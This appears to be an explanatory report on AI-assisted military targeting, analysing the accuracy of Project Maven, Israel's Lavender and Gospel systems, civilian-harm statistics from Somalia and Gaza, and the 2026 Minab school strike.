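A common pass mark for overlap is 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5. A box that matches no real object is a false alarm, and an object with no matching box is a miss. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so the same detector can get quite different scores depending on that threshold and on which errors the testers count.

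Early reports of Maven's accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true even of one detector, if the reports used different measures. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also raises 100 false alarms has found 80% of the vehicles, but only 44% of its detections are correct.

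The operators in Somalia had a more practical complaint, Manson explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model assessed each frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Maven then sent someone who knew their work to sit with them and adjust the display, for example by deciding whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

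### Why accuracy falls in a new place

A detector learns to identify trucks using whatever patterns separate the labelled trucks from everything else in its training images, and those patterns can include the background. If nearly every truck in the footage stood on pale dust, the model may partly rely on the contrast with the dust to find trucks, and testers won't discover this if their test images show the same dust.

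Maven's developers discovered that the algorithms became less accurate when they were used in new places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dry yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell which tanks had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage.

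These failures are all examples of distribution shift, but they need different remedies. Snow and jungle change the picture around a target that is still visible, so labelled pictures of snow and jungle should help. For wrecked tanks, people must first decide on new categories, because a model trained only with the label "tank" cannot mark one as destroyed. Manson describes boats with only one camera, where a single drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. If the drop hides the ship, more training won't help, but a second camera might.

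Camouflage and decoys are even harder to handle, because an enemy chooses them to defeat the detector and can change them once they stop working. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, lists decoys, dense foliage and snow as known obstacles for Maven in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

### What retraining repairs

When accuracy drops in new conditions, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of local images. Much of what the model has learned about edges, textures and shapes remains useful, so it needs fewer new labeled images than a model trained from scratch.

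Fine-tuning partly worked in Ukraine. The United States collected new satellite images, including pictures of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its vendors retrain the algorithms. Manson says that detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, "started to come back up", but doesn't say how high they rose. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Those numbers indicate that the system had become useful to the corps, but they don't measure how many of the locations were right.

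Three months is a long time at the start of a war, and nobody could photograph the Russian columns on the road until they were there. Preparing for a conflict that has not begun means guessing what the images will look like. Since 2023 the US military has gathered pictures of Chinese vessels to prepare for a possible conflict, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at sea was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data.

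Fine-tuning a model on images of snow in Ukraine also doesn't teach it to handle surf in Taiwan, and it may make the model worse at deserts unless developers keep some desert images in the training set. Someone also has to notice a problem before developers can fix it. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps recount seeing an algorithm's performance slip as the weather changed, after which developers quickly improved it. The corps was unusually well placed to catch this because it had engineers on hand and a 90-day cycle of development and exercises, and the organisers of an exercise can know where the targets are. In combat, an analyst may spot a false alarm by looking at the image, but the detector gives no alert for a vehicle it misses, so the analyst has nothing to check.

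### Sixty per cent against eighty-four

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts with the XVIII Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in some conditions, and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) later repeated the figure. Airwars applies it to desert terrain such as western Iraq, but in Manson's account the algorithms first became good enough to use in the desert, so it is safer to read the figure as describing difficult conditions in general.

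These tests required only identifying objects, not judging whether an object was a lawful target or who was standing beside it. The percentages also don't show how many false alarms came with the correct answers, which matters a great deal when real targets are rare.

Maven's team reasonably objected to comparing its algorithms with human analysts. For years it had no measure of human accuracy, and it argued that the two were doing different jobs, since software can search areas that no person would look at. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. If nobody would otherwise look, a detector that finds 60% of the vehicles is a clear gain, provided that an analyst checks what it flags. The human figure of 84% becomes the right comparison once a headquarters uses the detector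 to replace analysts who would have examined the imagery.

Those figures are almost three years old, and the models have probably improved since, but the accuracy figures published in 2026 mostly describe earlier years, and the newer figures measure speed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Manson is more worried and says people's ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. One officer told her about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Agreeing that quickly would be sensible if nearly all of the detections were right, but alarming if only 60% were.

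### Twenty people and two thousand

The Army's claim that about 20 people matched the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from Probasco's study. The study is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a visit to one exercise.

The comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, assigning them to units and firing. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early example in which software scanned satellite images of Fort Liberty in North Carolina and suggested a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank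 was not hidden, and no similar civilian vehicles were driving past it.

Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project by how efficient its targeting was. So the claim is about how much work a small staff can do, and Probasco doesn't report the number of wrong targets for either cell.

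Image recognition may not account for most of the reduction in staff. Without the software, staff gathered data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Maven from 2017 to 2021, said that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that only gathered the data could therefore allow a much smaller staff, even if its image recognition were mediocre.

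A later account also makes the claim stronger. Probasco says Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, but Airwars' account of a 2025 speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, says Maven can already do this. Airwars also reports Whitworth as saying that the 20 people exceeded the 2003 cell, while Probasco says they matched it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

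Records of civilian harm might show how often Maven is right in war, if exercises cannot. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), an Airwars investigation, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is a joint version of the same work, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures. The last row of the table below is derived from the other rows.

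| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase comes from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 would mean that strikes became more harmful on average, but that is uncertain. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about nine of 64 strikes and a little over 30 of 153. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

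Maven could still have caused the additional strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes there. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* recounts that President Obama had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016.

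Later strike counts also suggest that policy mattered more than software. Common Dreams reports counts of 63 American strikes in 2019 alone and 51 during President Biden's four-year term, when Maven spread through the US military. The number climbed again after Trump returned to office, and DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counted 106 acknowledged strikes in 2026 by early December.

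The comparison also counts strikes after Maven's arrival as strikes that used it. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so an unknown number of the 153 strikes took place without it. A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

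The casualty counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Its minimum of 91 is below the comparison's minimum of 104 for just four years, presumably because the comparison includes strikes that are less certainly American. Much of the data from before 2019 also came from a different organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the recording method may have changed partway through.

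By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). The command's internal documents listed seven reports of harm to at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) reported that none of the 150 people Amnesty International interviewed about the strikes had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about them.

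Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is correct. But because the figures are confounded, they can neither show that Maven increased harm nor rule out that it reduced it. The table could look the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made each one more dangerous.

### The van at Barisha

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection saves civilians. During the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that those civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That argument is incomplete, as a strike in Syria two years earlier shows.

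In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review.

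This detection was a success by the usual scoring, because the software found a vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was judging the vehicle to be a threat, and nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that Maven made that judgement. Yet without the detection, the commander might never have known that the vehicle was there. More detections give people more decisions to make, often quickly, and even a perfectly accurate detector would not improve those decisions.

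### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three people at a US base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a condolence letter dated January 2025. The letter did not describe the strike or how the military had chosen the target.

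Airwars and The Independent connected the two admissions in March 2026 and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The command had found no errors in how analysts vetted the target or estimated the danger to civilians.

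The replies are easier to reconcile than they look. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that none examined the technology behind the choice of target, so these assessments would not show that software was involved even if it was.

Officials acknowledged using AI in that night's strikes and acknowledged al-Rawi's death, but they did not say AI was used in the strike that killed him. Marijan therefore slightly overstates the case in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* by calling him the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Given what Moore said, AI probably was used in that strike. Even so, Maven may have identified the car correctly, and the failure may have been that nobody knew a student was standing next to it.

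Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the command's answer implies it keeps no record of where the intelligence behind a strike came from. In 2025 Whitworth said that the NGA had begun putting a standard label on intelligence products made with AI. The label came too late for al-Qaim, and it will help later investigators only if it stays attached to a detection through to the strike file.

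## Lavender in Gaza: a reported error rate and a brief human check

An analyst can often check whether Maven has correctly identified a truck by looking at the picture, but usually can't see whether a person belongs to an armed group. Israeli military software called Lavender reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and intelligence officers used the ratings to choose whom to bomb in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

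Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from two investigations. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, written for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Most of the insiders are anonymous, partly because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

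### Scoring people and proposing buildings

According to Abraham, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics those members shared, looked for the same ones among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Dwoskin's sources said a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone numbers or addresses, or were named in Hamas files. The military chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

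A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other physical objects as targets. It used intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks to produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and similar targets. One image-recognition tool searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that militants used to hide their digging. A former officer told Dwoskin that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Dwoskin also describes Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from other algorithms, so it may be less separate from Lavender than the usual contrast between people and buildings implies.

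A third program, Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked person entered the family home. Errors could occur if Lavender scored the wrong man highly, the military linked the right man to the wrong phone, or the phone was at home without him.

### What the 90% measured

For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that it identified Hamas affiliation with 90% accuracy. After that, Abraham's sources said, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

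Because the sample came from people Lavender had already selected, the 90% figure measures precision and does not show how many militants the software missed. Four of the officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people. If 10% of those were errors, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is only a rough guide to wrongful attacks, since 37,000 was the peak size of a list that kept changing and the army did not strike everyone on it.

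If the sample contained 300 people, chance in who was sampled means the true precision could plausibly have been between about 87% and 93%, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors on a list of 37,000. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not fix a problem with the definition of a correct answer.

Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and later as the share who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so it employed police officers and civil defence workers who were not fighters. If, for example, the checkers counted 270 of 300 people as correct, but 30 of those 270 worked only for the civilian government, precision would be 90% for affiliation with Hamas but 80% for membership of its military wing. Errors on the full list would then double to 7,400.

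A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers in the training data, so the software learned to treat those workers' communication patterns as suspicious. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked the resulting errors as correct.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For Lavender, these mean deciding which kinds of people are lawful targets, deciding whether a particular person belongs to one of those groups, and finding that person. Counting a civil defence worker as a fighter is a mistake about legal qualification, so a more accurate classifier would only repeat it more consistently.

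If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, they could also have missed some of its errors. For example, they could have confirmed that a phone belonged to a militant without noticing that his brother now carried it. Neither investigation reports what evidence the checkers used, or whether a second person labelled the sample independently.

### Lowering the threshold

A precision figure applies only to the threshold used to measure it. The invented figures below show what happens when an army lowers that threshold, assuming that people with higher scores are more likely to be militants.

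| Lowest score accepted | People marked | Militants | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 2,500 | 88% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 27,500 | 12,500 | 69% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the list but multiplies the errors by five. Half of the 20,000 added names are wrong, a much higher error rate than the overall precision of 69% suggests. An officer deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know the precision among the added names, because the decision puts those people at risk.

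A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army lowered the threshold. On days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. B. added that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. If the army measured the 90% figure at a stricter threshold, the figure did not apply to the names added on days when the threshold was lower.

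Precision could also have fallen without any change to the threshold. Frequent changes of phone and address may have helped to pick out militants in peacetime, but during the bombardment many civilians fled their homes and lost or shared their phones. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. A check two weeks into the war would have captured only part of this distribution shift. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while in use.

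### The twenty-second check

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man, often by voice. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or roughly one working week for five people.

The check could quickly catch one kind of error, a woman marked as a target. If the sample included women, precision after the check would have been somewhat above 90%. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and a check of the target's sex could not catch those. B. described his own contribution as "zero added value" apart from a stamp of approval.

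The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide and almost no other source of information. Lavender's users had the raw intelligence behind the score and usually had more time when the target was at home in bed. Their heavy reliance on the software was therefore mostly due to army policy, which told them they did not need to look further, though individual officers may also have trusted it too much.

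Some of them defended the policy. One said that checking a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person. B. had more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That worry about human judgement is reasonable, but the army could have used a consistent scoring system and still checked its recommendations. A second analyst could have reviewed the evidence without knowing the score, which would also have produced a running estimate of the system's precision.

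### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description in an April 2024 reply to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also said analysts had to examine each target independently.

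The IDF (2024) described the procedure more fully that June, in a statement it last updated in October 2026. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike before deciding whether to carry it out. Neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate it is. The IDF also said the tools reduce errors, but gave no error rate for either.

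These statements mainly describe what the rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did, especially with junior targets early in the war, so both accounts could be partly true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that the IDF may have intended Lavender as an intelligence repository, but that officers may have used it to validate targets, a possibility Nadibaidze and colleagues also report. Israeli experts quoted in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) placed the systems at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target. But if the only later check on someone's identity is whether he is male, the preliminary stage almost entirely determines who is targeted.

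The denial that the IDF uses any predictive system is harder to accept. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not call the tool Lavender, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think part of his description sounds more like Where's Daddy? than Lavender. Still, the lecture shows that the military had software that ranked people this way.

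### The dispute over review times

Dwoskin reported that the human check varied more, with analysts taking from three minutes to five hours to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. Before the war, they needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. In the Gaza division, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

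Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite this investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* and conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

Dwoskin's reporting supports only part of that reading. The range of vetting times contradicts any claim that every review took 20 seconds, but B. was describing one stage of review for junior targets. Dwoskin's sources also described checks only of whether the target was male, and attacks without corroboration. Dwoskin does not mention an accepted confidence level for Lavender. The best evidence for one is Abraham's report that the army approved the software at 90% accuracy and that officers moved the threshold.

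The two explanations are also compatible, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate has less reason to require a long review. A lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 62 hours per soldier. Not all of them were analysts, and they had other targets to vet, but over several weeks they could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each name. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that deliberately shortening the time for verification cannot excuse failing to take the precautions the law requires.

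Kahn and her co-authors make a stronger case when they emphasise human rules. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. At 90% precision, ten strikes would be aimed at nine militants and one wrong man, and the lower limit would permit up to 150 civilian deaths. These are limits, not death counts, and B. said the limit fell to five at one point. Even so, a perfectly accurate Lavender would have removed only the wrong man from the ten targets and left the limit for the other nine unchanged.

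Estimates of how many civilians were present also had problems. A soldier told Dwoskin about a program that his unit had to use for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It estimated how many people remained in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. As the soldier described it, the formula did not account for phones that were off or children who had none. In a district of 1,000 people living in families of five, with one working phone per family, the display would show 20% and turn green even if everyone was at home.

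David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point about rules in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024). He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, because outsiders had no independent access to the system. But human rules and software errors can't be fully separated here, because the loose definition of an operative was a human rule that, once it was in the training data, also made the software more likely to select civilians.

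Commanders may not have known when they were relying on software. Analysts could open a prediction to see the information behind it, but former senior officials told Dwoskin that reports to leaders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. An internal audit also found that some Arabic-language tools could not correctly interpret key slang. A commander who did not know which findings came from those tools could not discount them.

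### Testimony and documents

The claims about Lavender vary widely in how well outsiders can check them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lavender and Gospel exist and analysts use them | IDF statements |
| Gospel helped the military bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023 | IDF press release, reported by Dwoskin |
| Israeli software ranked people by likeness to militants, with an adjustable threshold | Recorded lecture and slides, obtained by Abraham |
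| Lavender marked 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers; the IDF denies that such a kill list exists |
| A sampled check found 90% accuracy | Anonymous officers; neither investigation published the check |
| Reviews took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, B. |
| Some reviews checked only the target's sex | Anonymous sources in both investigations |
| The army cut the corroboration rule from two sources to one | Two anonymous people, reported by Dwoskin |

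According to *Kill Lists* in the London Review of Books, another reporter's sources confirmed that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? were widely used. This makes their use more certain but does not verify the numbers, and the same officers may have spoken to more than one reporter. The figures of 3,700 errors and 206 hours are therefore calculations based on testimony, and a document from the sampled check could change the error figure considerably.

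### More targets, even if all are lawful

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have a different concern that would remain even if Lavender and Gospel made no mistakes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that the law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. Software helps them find more targets, so they can come much closer to using all the force the law allows.

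Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and a system that finds 50 a day, more than 180 times the rate. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, claimed an even larger increase, from 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel to 100 a day with it.

Software can reduce the civilian deaths per strike and still increase total deaths by making more strikes possible. If it halves the deaths per strike but leads to ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians die. The IDF told Dwoskin that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate, but greater accuracy alone doesn't show that fewer civilians died overall. In Somalia, most of the rise in recorded deaths after Maven's arrival came from an increase in the number of strikes.

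Shereshevsky, who also helped run an experiment on how Israeli personnel respond to such software, says this argument is theoretical. Some evidence from Gaza fits it. Dwoskin reports that the military's stock of targets ran low early in the war and that Gospel refilled it, so the bombing could continue uninterrupted. The military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, by its own count.

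Other evidence points to policy. According to Abraham, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as an assassination target, regardless of rank, and turned to Lavender because it did not know who the junior members were. Lavender made that decision practical to carry out but did not cause it. An officer also described bombing evacuated high-rises for "deterrence", which required no list of militants. Supporters of the technology argue that finding targets faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army in such a bitter conflict would have caused much less destruction without the software.

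Shereshevsky and Shany discuss tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law could presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if it harms more than a fixed number of civilians, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that stricter limits might encourage the other side to place more fighters among civilians. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would still have excluded most of the people Lavender marked, since Abraham's sources described most of them as junior.

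## The Minab school strike: outdated data in a fast targeting process

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was easy to identify as a school because its playground was visible from space, whereas in Gaza it was often hard to tell whether a person belonged to an armed group. American target records still listed the building as military.

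The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account rests on satellite images, videos, witnesses and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

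The school kept its ties to the IRGC. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers on the base, and others came from Minab's Baluch minority. A school for officers' children is still a civilian building. Its existence was public, since it had its own website and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

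### The analyst's note

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. An American official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school, but word of the discovery did not reach other staffs and agencies.

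The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the official database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Each site has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For Minab, that agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

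The DIA also had little reason to look at Minab. The New York Times reports that the agency had focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had not treated the Iranian navy as a top priority. President Trump then made that navy a main target of the war, so a neglected part of the database became important.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should have shown a school, because a 2018 satellite picture already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Newer imagery would have helped, but someone also had to check whether the site's label still matched it.

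### From the target list to the strike

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades. Planners added hundreds of other sites in the last weeks before the war, and the Washington Post could not establish whether the school was among them. The Post's sources differed on what the military thought the building was. One said the records listed it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

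The DIA sent Central Command a code that marked the school building as a military target, and officers there used the data to create coordinates for the strike. When DIA data are old, officers are supposed to check them against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. Reviewers normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new images. American doctrine also includes an optional step for vetting the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone at Central Command requested either check for Minab.

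On the morning of the strike, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a father who lost two sons told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit.

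The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils for safety. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

Airwars made the most careful count of the dead. It identified 157 people by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 26 were school staff, and it puts the total between 157 and 168. Most other figures are close to this:

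- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children.
- Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, give at least 157, also including 120 children.
- Michigan Public (2026), a radio station carrying an NPR report, gave at least 165 in March.
- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026).
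- Iranian officials and state media said in March that at least 175 people had died.

The highest death toll, 182, comes from Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of dead, so the higher figure may come from mistaking that total for the number of children.

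American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by the 38th day. The pace on the first day was about three times the average for the rest of that period.

### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System was central to the whole campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven found the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it. According to the Washington Post, Maven also suggested targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

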